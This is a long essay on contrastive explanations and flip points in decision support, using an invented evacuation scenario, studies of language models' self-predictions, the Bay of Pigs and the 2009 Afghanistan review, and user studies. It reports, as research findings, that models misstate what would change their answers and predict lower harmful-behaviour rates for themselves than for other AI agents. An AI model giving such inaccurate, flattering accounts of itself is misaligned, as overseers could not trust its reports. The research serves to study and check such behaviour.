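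That seems to conflict with the 2025 study, which found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. But Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar each edit was to the original text, not how close it came to the smallest edit that would work. A model can succeed on their test without knowing where its decision boundary lies, because a small edit, such as replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review, can greatly change the meaning. They also tested very small models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among smaller models but saw no clear trend among the leading commercial ones, so size may matter only up to a point.

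Kalyvas and colleagues also varied the instructions. One version told the model to identify the evidence behind its classification and then edit that evidence. These edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human readers had marked as important, but they changed the model's classification less often. This is worrying because a careful staff might well give the same instruction, asking the model to list the decisive factors and then state what would change its recommendation. The answer would read more like a good officer's reasoning but describe the system less accurately. The staff should therefore choose between such instructions by rerunning the model with the stated changes, not by how sensible the answers look.

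### Tests of later models

Later models still make simple mistakes about themselves. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine types of question, including whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. In one example, the researchers inserted a short misleading statement into an easy arithmetic problem. GPT-5.5's answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same.

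A model can score well on such questions without knowing what would change its recommendation. If only 5 per cent of edits change its answer, it can be right 95 per cent of the time by always predicting no change. A model that recommends the airlift almost regardless of the briefing, for example, could correctly answer "no" to nearly every what-if question. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how much better a model does than a fixed guess. By that measure, some smaller models beat several of the strongest ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answers.

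A model may also be least reliable about the influences it ought to resist. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how often they would behave in various ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was just 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they could read the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, so the models showed no special knowledge of themselves. They also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

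Suppose the minister asks, "Would you have recommended the convoy if the briefing had said that I preferred it?" A model is likely to answer no, whether or not that is true. The minister could check the answer by adding that preference to the briefing and running the model again.

Blandfort and Pawar's result only appears to contradict the self-knowledge advantage that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found, because one study concerns rates of behaviour across many situations and the other concerns the reasons for a single answer. The advantage was also small, and both studies suggest that a model's account of itself consists largely of general knowledge about how such models behave.

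Training can improve a model's account of its own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues trained three open models on questions of this kind, and all three improved. In some comparisons, however, a different model trained on the same task predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour may teach it to describe how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Introspective Coupling*, mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it to predict whether its answer would change if they removed something from the prompt, such as a hint at the answer. The training examples described the model's behaviour before training, which shifted somewhat during training. Where the old and new behaviour differed, its predictions matched the new behaviour in 79, 82 and 63 per cent of cases on three tasks. The predictions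 tracked the new behaviour only when the training also discouraged the model from changing its behaviour much.

Another experiment resembles a staff's use of weighted criteria. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a sceptical review, describes how Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights. The weights the models reported correlated with those behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. They may, however, have learned a fact about themselves during training without being able to observe how they decide. That would not matter to the minister if the reports were accurate, but correlations of about 0.5 leave roughly three-quarters of the variation in the weights unexplained.

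### Reruns and altered briefings

No published study appears to have asked a language model what would reverse its recommendation in a military operation or a crisis and then checked the answer by rerunning the model. The nearest equivalent is a medical study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), which gave six models 150 medical exam questions. For each question, the researchers named an alternative answer and asked for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that answer correct, which is very close to asking "why not the convoy?" about a military recommendation.

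Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3 per cent) succeeded. In one successful attempt, a model raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of a drug. In one failed attempt, a model changed a man to a woman, but its answer stayed the same. The models were small or fairly old, and another language model judged whether each change was realistic, so 25 per cent is a poor guide to how a current model would do on an evacuation.

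A staff can run its own test by writing several versions of the briefing that differ only in the airfield's chances and giving each version to the model many times, always in a new conversation. The results below are invented.

| Airfield's chances in the briefing | Runs out of 20 that recommend the airlift |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 19 |
| 0.65 | 18 |
| 0.60 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 9 |
| 0.40 | 2 |

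If the model had given 0.69 as its flip point, these results would show that it was wrong, because it still recommends the airlift in 18 of 20 runs at 0.65 and switches somewhere between 0.6 and 0.5. The advice itself is also a problem, because at 0.6 the model usually recommends the airlift even though the airlift's expected score is 60 and the convoy's is 69. The staff would have to find out what else is influencing the model or stop relying on it for this comparison.

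Twenty runs of each briefing show only roughly where the recommendation switches. A model that was equally likely to recommend either option would choose the airlift between 6 and 14 times in about 96 per cent of such tests. More runs would narrow this range, but the number of runs multiplies when several assumptions vary together. Testing five values of each of the evacuation's six numbers, one number at a time, takes 25 briefings and 500 runs, while testing every combination takes 15,625 briefings and more than 300,000 runs. A reasonable compromise is to test the numbers one at a time and then add the combinations that a single enemy action could produce.

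The staff should also try changes that ought to make no difference, such as listing the convoy first or rewording a sentence. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests of explanations often ignore both this sensitivity to wording and the variation between identical runs. It notes that removing a comma can be enough to change a model's output. If changing the order of the options reverses the recommendation, the order is a flip condition, though a model is unlikely to mention it.

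Repeated runs can also reveal assumptions that nobody thought to vary. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same event several times, then compared pairs of forecasts to find factual questions that the forecasts answered differently. They call such a question a crux if a different answer might have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to name the cruxes in advance.

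The two methods found largely different questions. For 59 basketball games, the researchers pooled up to 25 questions from each method and grouped those with the same meaning. On average, 13.4 per cent of the groups contained questions from both methods, compared with the 39.2 per cent expected if the questions had been mixed at random. For 15 events in areas such as politics and economics, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 per cent. Reber and colleagues describe this as worse than a random shuffle, which means that the two lists were mostly about different things, not that the models would have done better by guessing. The models were mostly small, and for the 15 events, the model that named cruxes in advance had not seen the web pages that the forecasts used.

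If language models behave the same way with evacuations, a staff that wants to know what the recommendation depends on should run the model several times and compare its reasons. One run might assume that the enemy has enough artillery for only one target, while another assumes a general attack. The staff could then state each assumption in the briefing, one at a time, and see whether the recommendation changes. Reber and colleagues did not test their cruxes this way, so they do not show which ones would have changed a forecast. Comparing runs also misses any assumption that all the runs share. If every run assumes that the neighbouring country will let the aircraft fly over, that permission will not show up as a difference between them.

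### A language model that only narrates a solver

The staff can avoid many of these problems by letting a conventional program, or solver, compare the options and calculate the flip points. The language model then only translates questions and answers, as in the planning system that Fouilhé and colleagues built. Herrewijnen and colleagues favour this role for language models but warn that the narration can distort a faithful explanation by omitting, overinterpreting or inventing causes. They recommend restrictive prompts, fixed output formats and a verification step, but they have not tested this approach.

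The language model can mistranslate a question before passing it to the solver. Suppose the minister asks, "What if the road were safer?" The model might translate this as a road that is more likely to be open and raise *q* from 0.7 to 0.8. The convoy would then score 76, and the airlift would still win with 80. Or it might translate it as a blocked road being less disastrous and raise that score from 20 to 60. The convoy would then score 81 and win. The solver would calculate correctly in both cases, so the system should restate the question it solved along with the answer.

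The language model can also make mistakes when it puts the solver's result into words. Suppose the solver finds that the convoy becomes the better choice if *p* falls below 0.69 and nothing else changes. The language model might write that "the airlift is the better choice as long as the airfield is more likely than not to stay usable". That is false when *p* is 0.6, because the convoy is then the better choice. Checking that every number in the text also appears in the solver's output would miss this mistake, because the sentence contains no number.

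A better check turns the sentence back into a formal claim and has the solver test it. Here the solver would try *p* = 0.6, find that the convoy wins by 69 to 60, and reject the sentence. If the same language model does both translations, it may make the same mistake twice, so a different program or a person should do the second one. The check also cannot detect omissions. "The convoy wins if the airfield's chances fall below 0.69" would pass even though it leaves out the condition that nothing else changes. For important results, it is safer to have a program insert the numbers into sentences someone wrote in advance.

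The design works only if the solver makes the recommendation. If the language model reads the solver's results and then recommends an option itself, the solver's flip points may not apply to that recommendation, and the staff must again rerun the whole system to find what would change it. The same problem arises if the language model chooses the solver's inputs. For example, it might read that the runway has survived two attacks and enter 0.8 for the airfield. The solver could then correctly report that the recommendation changes at 0.69, but not which words in the briefing would have led the language model to enter a lower number.

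## How the choice of alternative can mislead

Suppose the adviser who briefs the minister wants the airlift to go ahead. When the minister asks how sure the staff is, the adviser replies that the airlift is better than the sealift unless the airfield's chances, *p*, fall below 50 per cent. This is correct, because the airlift scores 100*p* and the sealift always scores 50. The staff's estimate of *p* is 0.8, so the minister will probably conclude that it could be badly wrong without affecting the choice. But the adviser has not mentioned the convoy, which scores higher than the airlift once *p* falls below 0.69.

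| Airfield's chances (*p*) | Airlift | Convoy | Sealift | Better of airlift and sealift | Best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 69 | 50 | Airlift | Airlift |
| 0.6 | 60 | 69 | 50 | Airlift | Convoy |
| 0.4 | 40 | 69 | 50 | Sealift | Convoy |

The comparison with sealift makes the margin for error look like 30 percentage points when it is 11. The recommendation doesn't change at 50 per cent, because the convoy is the best option both just above and just below that figure. It is also easy to slip from "better than sealift" to "best". Someone who has just been discussing sealift could sincerely say, "The airlift stays best unless the airfield's chances fall below 50 per cent", which would be true if sealift were the only alternative.

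The foil also determines which differences the minister hears about. Compared with sealift, the airlift takes four hours instead of 30 and gets everyone out by nightfall. The escorted convoy also gets everyone out by nightfall, so the airlift's only advantages over it are that it is four hours faster and lets a platoon stay at the hospital.

Which foil misleads depends on what the listener cares about, so sealift is not always the comparison that makes the airlift look best. If the minister mainly fears a complete failure, an adviser who favors the airlift would do better to mention only the convoy. A failed airlift scores 0, which is much closer to a blocked convoy's 20 than to sealift's guaranteed 50.

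### Reasons that hold against only some alternatives

Contrastivism about reasons is the view that a fact is a reason for an action only relative to a set of alternatives. It bears on whether a choice is justified, whereas Lipton's Difference Condition concerns what caused the choice. Snedegar (2014), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, defends the view with an example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. A friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a lemon one.

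Lillehammer's (2017) *Contrastive Reasons*, a review of Snedegar's later book, gives an example closer to the minister's position. Someone about to lose their job has a reason to leave their savings alone rather than spend them all on drink. It is less obvious that they have a reason to leave the savings alone rather than invest them in learning new skills. If their adviser mentions only drink, they may never think of training.

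In the evacuation, the need to have everyone out by nightfall is a reason to fly rather than go by sea, but not to fly rather than send an escorted convoy. On Snedegar's view, the argument "We have to be out by nightfall, so we should fly" is incomplete until someone specifies the alternatives. Another review of his book, also titled *Contrastive Reasons*, reports that he thinks it is a mistake even to ask whether a fact is a reason for something without alternatives in view.

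One objection is that this puts too few constraints on reasons. If what counts as a reason relative to one set of alternatives is independent of what counts as a reason relative to another, the same fact might be a reason to fly rather than drive, to drive rather than sail, and to sail rather than fly, in which case it couldn't help anyone choose among the three.

Snedegar accepts that the view needs a constraint and takes one from the common idea that reasons have to do with promoting objectives. Roughly, a fact is a reason for one action rather than another if it helps explain why the first action promotes some objective better. This rules out the circle for any single objective. If flying gets people out faster than driving, and driving gets them out faster than sailing, then flying must be faster than sailing. Reasons that serve different objectives can still conflict, as when flying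 is faster than sailing but has a worse worst case, but every theory of reasons has to allow for that.

The reply also helps the minister ask what objective a reason serves and how well each of the other options serves it. The airlift and the escorted convoy both meet the nightfall deadline, so the deadline isn't a reason to prefer either one. An adviser could avoid this objection by changing the objective as well as the foil. If the aim is to get people out as soon as possible, speed becomes a reason to prefer the airlift to the convoy too.

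Snedegar treats "ought" the same way in *Contrastivism about reasons and ought*. It may be true that the government ought to fly people out rather than use ships, but false that it ought to fly them out rather than use the road. Contrastivists restrict the inferences people can make from one "ought" to another, so they have to explain why the good ones still hold, a difficulty Snedegar acknowledges in *Deontic Reasoning Across Contexts*. If the government ought to choose the airlift from all three options, it surely ought to choose the airlift over sealift. The reverse inference, from "rather than sealift" to "rather than anything else", misled the minister.

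Someone who rejects contrastivism can explain the examples more simply. The birthday is a reason to bake either cake, but it supports both equally, so it doesn't favour one over the other. On this account, each option has its own reasons, and "rather than" only compares their strength. The minister doesn't need to settle the dispute, because on either view a consideration that counts heavily against sealift may not favour either the airlift or the convoy over the other.

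### Zapata and Trinidad

Early in 1961 the CIA was planning to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing a brigade of Cuban exiles near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast close to the Escambray mountains. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, evaluated the plan in February. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, they called the site the best area in Cuba for the mission and gave the plan a "fair chance" of ultimate success.

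On 11 March, President John F. Kennedy said he could not endorse anything so "spectacular". He wanted a quiet landing, preferably at night, that would not look like an American invasion. The CIA's planners had until 15 March to find alternatives, and they produced three: a landing at Preston on the north coast, another between Trinidad and Cienfuegos, and a third in the Zapata area by the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles west of Trinidad.

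The Chiefs told Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, that Zapata was the best of the three, but that none of the three was as feasible or as likely to succeed as the Trinidad plan.

After the invasion failed, Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor to lead an inquiry. The Taylor Committee's report (1961), which the State Department later published, gives two slightly different accounts of what happened to the Chiefs' preference. Its narrative says that some senior civilian officials, including McNamara, seem to have "overlooked" it, while its conclusions say that it "apparently never reached" the senior civilians. The first account fits the evidence better, because the Chiefs had addressed their memorandum to McNamara. The memorandum probably arrived without anyone taking in the sentence about Trinidad.

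McNamara's account supports this. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of his interview, he told the committee he had understood that both the CIA and the Chiefs preferred Zapata to Trinidad. The Chiefs had written the opposite. He thought Zapata had the advantages of an airstrip and probably lighter defences. The notes are not verbatim, and McNamara was explaining a failure in which he had a part, but the admission was unflattering. General Earle Wheeler, the director of the Joint Staff, told the same committee that Zapata was the "least objectionable" of the three alternatives, which does not mean it was preferred to Trinidad.

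The documents do not explain the misunderstanding, but they suggest how it could have arisen. On 16 March, the day after the Chiefs reported, Richard Bissell of the CIA presented a modified Zapata plan, which he thought was better on balance than Trinidad, the plan he had recommended five days earlier. McNamara could therefore have heard in quick succession that the Chiefs ranked Zapata first and that Zapata was better than Trinidad. Both reports were accurate, but the Chiefs' ranking covered only the three new plans, and the preference for Zapata over Trinidad was Bissell's.

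The Chiefs' wording may not have helped. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* recounts that they called the Bay of Pigs plan "feasible" but judged Trinidad's prospects better. They also warned that the Bay of Pigs area was hard to reach, which might limit support from the Cuban population. A busy reader looking for a verdict could easily stop at "feasible" and miss these reservations.

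Kennedy had already rejected Trinidad, so ranking the three remaining plans made sense if the only question was which of them to choose. But his demand for a quiet landing worked like a constraint added to a planning model, and it ruled out the Chiefs' preferred plan. Finding out what was lost required comparing the best plan that met the demand with the best plan that didn't. Kennedy could still have relaxed the demand or called off the operation, and a ranking of three landing sites could not help him decide whether to do either.

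A direct comparison with Trinidad would also have drawn attention to the mountains. The committee found that the president and senior officials had been greatly influenced by the belief that the brigade could turn to guerrilla warfare if it lost the beachhead. This belief proved wrong. But McNamara already knew Trinidad was closer to the mountains and believed the men could reach them through the swamp anyway, so hearing the Chiefs' true ranking might not have changed his mind.

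The case also does not show that the misunderstanding caused the defeat. The committee identified the immediate cause as a shortage of ammunition, which became much worse when Castro's aircraft attacked the supply ships. Its members included Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, one of the Chiefs, who both had an interest in how it divided the blame.

These documents contain no sign that anyone deliberately hid the Chiefs' preference, and the evidence on the comparison with Trinidad points to an accident. McNamara denied that Bissell had been selling the operation. The National Security Archive (2026), a research organisation in Washington, is harsher. Its summary of the CIA's internal inquiry says that CIA officials misled the White House into believing success was still likely, but that charge concerns the odds of success rather than the comparison with Trinidad.

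### The options for Afghanistan in 2009

Leaders sometimes suspect that a staff has arranged the list of options so that only one looks sensible. In autumn 2009, President Barack Obama was deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), the options in one November meeting were about 85,000, 40,000, 30,000 to 35,000, and 20,000. Obama objected that two of the four were unrealistic and the other two were almost the same, which left him with only one option. In NATO's terms, the largest and smallest options failed the test of viability, and the middle two failed the test of exclusivity.

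Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed and said the officers had tried to present a range of options. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, maintained in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that the military leaders had no coordinated plan to force the president into a decision. The officers also had a reasonable argument on the substance. They thought a much smaller force could not protect the Afghan population, which they took to be the task, and a staff should not pad a list with plans it expects to fail.

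Sending 40,000 troops looks restrained beside sending 85,000, so an officer who wanted 40,000 had a motive to include the larger figure. But an officer who sincerely believed that only a number near 40,000 was both adequate and feasible might have produced the same list. The list alone therefore cannot settle whether the larger option was meant to steer the choice. Obama eventually approved 30,000.

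### Remedies and what they cost

The minister has the same difficulty telling an accident from a deliberate choice. Suppose the staff wrote the sentence about 50 per cent yesterday, when the road was certainly blocked. The convoy then scored only 20, so sealift was the runner-up and 50 per cent was the correct flip point. The road has since reopened, but nobody has revised the sentence. The minister now reads exactly what an adviser intent on flying would have written. A good remedy should therefore work without establishing the adviser's motive.

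One possibility is to require every answer to compare the recommendation with the runner-up. This rule is easy to apply, and it works well against accidentally misleading comparisons, because a program can identify the runner-up again whenever an estimate changes. In the evacuation, the program would replace 50 per cent with 69 per cent as soon as the staff updated the road's chances.

The rule is weaker against an adviser who can add options. Suppose the adviser lists a second airlift with slightly different aircraft, which scores 99 if the airfield is usable and 0 if it is not. Its expected score is 0.8 × 99 = 79.2, so it replaces the convoy as runner-up. Because both airlifts need the same airfield, the second trails the original by less as *p*, the chance that the airfield is usable, drops, but never overtakes it. The adviser could then say truthfully that no drop in *p* would make the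 runner-up better than the original airlift. The rule works only if someone enforces the exclusivity test and removes near copies.

An explanation that compares the recommendation only with the runner-up can also omit the option that matters most to the minister. The convoy has the second-highest expected score, but a minister who wants the best worst-case outcome should choose sealift, which a comparison with the convoy alone would omit.

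Giving flip points against every option avoids this. For the evacuation, the result is short enough to read.

| Assumption | Value used | Convoy overtakes airlift | Sealift overtakes airlift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield stays usable (*p*) | 0.8 | Below 0.69 | Below 0.50 |
| Airlift's score if the airfield is usable | 100 | Below 86.25 | Below 62.5 |
| Airlift's score if it is not | 0 | Below −55 | Below −150 |
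| Road is open (*q*) | 0.7 | Above 0.857 | No effect |
| Sealift's score | 50 | No effect | Above 80 |

The adviser can no longer choose which listed option to mention, which guards against both accidental and deliberate selection. But the table can be long. Ten options and 20 numerical assumptions could produce 180 flip points, and an adviser with a stake in the choice could easily hide the important one among them. A reader might also mistake 0.50 for a point at which the recommendation changes. It would help to put the nearest flip point first and name the option that becomes preferred there, as Phillippo and colleagues' program does for medical treatments, with the full table available to anyone who wants it. The table still leaves out any option that the staff left out, and it doesn't show whether the staff scored the convoy fairly.

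Leaders can also name the foil themselves, which takes the choice away from the adviser and corrects an accidentally misleading foil if the leader happens to think of the right alternative. But the leader has to know that the alternative exists, which is harder when the staff has shown only one plan. The answer also depends on who gives it. If Kennedy had asked "why Zapata rather than Trinidad?", Bissell could have explained why the modified plan was better, while the Chiefs could have explained why they preferred Trinidad. Asking both would have been worthwhile, since their disagreement was more informative than either answer alone.

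If the adviser controls the list of options, a separate team that generates its own is the only one of these remedies that can add what is missing. It can also help when an honest staff has stopped looking for alternatives. But the team needs people, time and access to secret information, and it may propose plans that the specialists know to be impossible. If it takes its estimates from the original staff, it will also inherit their errors. In the evacuation, with nightfall ten hours away, the minister might be able to spare only one or two officers for an hour.

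The Joint Staff made this kind of independent check in early 1961, but producing an alternative is no use if the comparison doesn't reach the person deciding. Wheeler told the committee that the staff's intelligence and operations sections had done their own survey to find the best landing beach in Cuba and had also arrived at Trinidad. The work was sound, but its conclusion still failed to register with McNamara two months later.

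Secrecy was part of the trouble. Officials kept few records of the meetings, and usually handed out papers at the start and collected them at the end. McNamara told the committee that in future he would allow only decisions based on written documents. This rule would have reduced the confusion, but the Chiefs had already put their preference for Trinidad in writing.

Kennedy's own remedy was a directive of June 1961, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, which told the Chiefs that he expected their advice to reach him "direct and unfiltered". This guards against an intermediary who drops half of a ranking, by mistake or on purpose, but it takes more of the president's time. It also cannot make advisers repeat an unwelcome comparison. The Chiefs considered the Zapata plan four more times after 15 March and did not oppose it,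 which the committee said gave others the impression that they approved.

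## Whether contrastive explanations help people decide

Even an honest comparison with the right alternative may not improve the minister's decision. An explanation can please people, increase their trust in the system, improve their understanding or help them decide better, and researchers often measure one of these effects and draw conclusions about another. Deciding better includes rejecting bad advice. If the airfield figure were a typing error, a minister who heard a clear explanation of why the program ranked the airlift above the convoy might be satisfied, trust the program and understand its reasoning, but still approve the wrong plan.

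### Leaving out what the foil shares

*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a way to shorten explanations and tests its effect on preference, trust and self-rated understanding. The method applies to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, like the household robot that ordered beer. Such an agent's library of plans forms a tree. Each goal branches into smaller goals or alternative ways of achieving it, and the branches end in actions.

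In one example, an agent can get coffee from the kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, either the agent's own or someone else's. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts: the goal was kitchen coffee, the agent had a card, a staff card was available, the colleague was out, the agent's own card ranked above a borrowed one, and kitchen coffee ranked above shop coffee. The answer to "why your own card rather than someone else's?" has only two of these parts, that the agent had a card and that its own card ranked higher.

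The program shortens the answer in four steps:

1. Find the point in the tree where the action and the foil separate.
2. Drop the goals and conditions above that point, because the action and the foil share them.
3. Drop the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the asker would have questioned those actions if they had been surprising.
4. Keep the conditions and preferences that decided between the branches.

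If the person asking names no foil, the program works out an answer for every action the agent could have taken instead and combines the answers. In a test on 1,000 random trees, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length as full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

For "why fly rather than drive?", the method would keep the fact that the airfield is usable and the preference for flying, and drop the shared assumption that citizens can reach the assembly point. It could explain the preference only if the designers had recorded a reason, so the minister would learn more from the staff's scores of 80 and 69.

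### What participants preferred and what they trusted

Winikoff received 161 responses to an online survey. He excluded 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Depending on their group, they saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios.

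| What the system did | Contrastive explanation, in short | Participants preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | The ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed the batter by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Full |
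| Drone gave supplies to a rescuer | It had reached the rescuer with the supplies | Neither, clearly |
| Drone flew towards the supply depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | Neither, clearly |

The foil for using the spatula was tossing the pancake, which also makes sense only when the first side is ready, so the contrastive explanation left that fact out. Winikoff suggests that participants were not thinking of tossing the pancake. The drone explanation probably had the same problem. Its foil was charging the battery, which also makes sense only when the battery is low, so the explanation didn't mention the low battery, the one fact that most people would have wanted. A system that guesses the minister's foil wrongly could also leave out a fact the minister wants.

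Trust followed a different pattern from preference. The table gives each group's median trust on a five-point scale.

| System | Contrastive explanations | No explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

Elsewhere, the paper reports the two figures for full explanations the other way round, but they are the lowest either way. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems, but not significantly more than no explanation. In the spatula and low-battery scenarios, people who saw full explanations were also less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw no explanation.

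These results are better evidence that long explanations can reduce trust than that contrastive ones increase it. The published full explanations for the last two scenarios also seem to contain an error. They say the drone's task was to guide the rescuer, when it was to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions leave this statement out. If participants saw the same wording, the error may account for some of the lost trust in the drone.

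The two groups that received explanations did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail. Contrastive explanations improved self-rated understanding in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04). Six independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about a quarter of the time.

The robot and the drone acted sensibly in every scenario, so more trust was always appropriate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether contrastive explanations help people notice a mistake or make them trust a faulty system more.

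Earlier studies that Winikoff cites also found that the effects can differ. In one study of self-driving cars, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding but did make people better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss. In another, people who received explanations were less likely to follow the system's recommendations.

### People who explored plans for themselves

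The second user study by Krarup and colleagues is closer to how a staff would use a planner. They asked 20 volunteers to imagine working in the warehouse with the robots Tom and Jerry, and to question the robots' plan until they were satisfied. All 20 could ask for an alternative plan containing their suggestion. Ten also saw the differences between the two plans highlighted and their costs compared.

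Those ten rated their satisfaction with the explanations at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others. They also asked more questions, an average of 5.1 compared with 3.7, and spent about three minutes longer. Everyone could see the alternative plan, so this is evidence for highlighting the differences, not for contrastive explanation as a whole.

The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0000001 suggests. With 20 people, the researchers' test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.00003, so they probably treated each person's answers to several statements as if they came from different people. Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict the planner's behaviour or choose a better plan.

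*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* does include a small study of the plans people reached. Participants planned deliveries by two trucks with limited fuel. They aimed for a high score, earning points for each property their plan satisfied, such as delivering a certain package or avoiding a certain road. The study compared using the planning tool with and without explanations of which properties conflict, and the paper describes the outcome as encouraging. However, the participants were six planning researchers from the developers' own university who already knew the method.

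Using points also removes the hardest part of the task, which is deciding how much each property matters, as the developers partly acknowledge. They designed the method for people who find it hard to put their preferences into numbers, but once every property has a number, a planner can search for the highest total without anyone's help. The minister has to weigh keeping the platoon at the hospital against getting everyone out by nightfall, and participants with fixed points never face that kind of choice.

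### Learning from a system that is sometimes wrong

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people learned and whether they rejected bad advice. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. They did five tasks alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone to show what they had learned. The researchers set the simulated AI to be right 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for people without help.

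One task concerned Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates. Some participants saw a one-sided explanation that listed everything in favour of pilates. Others read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better but does less for flexibility. A model trained on the choices of people who had no AI help predicted this alternative, or foil. Another group saw a random foil, and a further group chose an exercise before reading why the AI's suggestion was better.

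| Help received | Correct afterwards, working alone | Correct while receiving help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 31% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations, although the difference was only about 0.4 of a question out of five. Those who saw a random foil scored 41 per cent, not clearly different from the 47 per cent for a predicted one (p = 0.09). The study is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that a foil should match the mistake a person is likely to make. Even a small improvement in skill would be worth having for a staff that uses a planner every week, but it matters less to a minister who may never order another evacuation.

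Contrastive explanations did not protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, only 14 per cent of answers from people with AI help were correct, compared with 29 per cent from people without it. The study's design may explain why the contrast did not help. When the AI erred, it recommended the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose, and the predicted foil was their next most likely mistake, so participants were comparing two wrong answers.

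In the evacuation, a minister who compared the airlift only with sealift would be in the same position if the convoy were best. Buçinca and colleagues accept that someone still needs to test what happens when the foil is better than the recommendation. The foil should be better more often when it is the runner-up, because a small error is most likely to have kept that option out of first place.

How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they improved. Those who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, gave more correct answers but also followed more bad advice. People who had to choose before hearing from the AI felt less competent and less free than those who saw a contrastive explanation before choosing, but the two groups did not differ significantly in learning. A staff that evaluated an explanation tool only by asking officers what they thought of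 it could therefore easily pick the wrong design.

### Evidence for and against every option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to the usual kind of contrastive explanation because it justifies a recommendation the system has already made. He compares such a system to a friend called Bluster, who always says what to do and then argues for it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision aids to be more like Prudence, and he calls this approach evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend one, and users can ask it to compare any two options.

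For the evacuation, such a system might show the minister this table in place of a recommendation.

| Course of action | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Airlift | Takes four hours; platoon stays at the hospital | One-in-five chance of complete failure |
| Convoy with escort | Everyone out by nightfall; scores 20 even if the road is blocked | Platoon must leave the hospital; three-in-ten chance of a blocked road |
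| Sealift | Same result whatever happens | Takes 30 hours and misses nightfall |

Miller draws on research into how experts decide. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind about all the possible diagnoses did not do much better. Trainees who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best. A system that gives reasons only for its own recommendation does not help people look for evidence against it.

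When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This shows what people like in principle, but in experiments he cites, participants disliked designs that made them think harder, even though those designs reduced their reliance on wrong advice. He acknowledges that evaluative AI will probably take more effort and that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. He intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

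Miller's criticism is fair when the system tells the minister only that the airlift is faster than the convoy. It applies less to a flip condition, such as "The convoy becomes the better choice if the airfield's chances fall below 0.69." This is the kind of evidence Miller wants, because it shows the minister when to reject the recommendation. A table of evidence could also include flip points.

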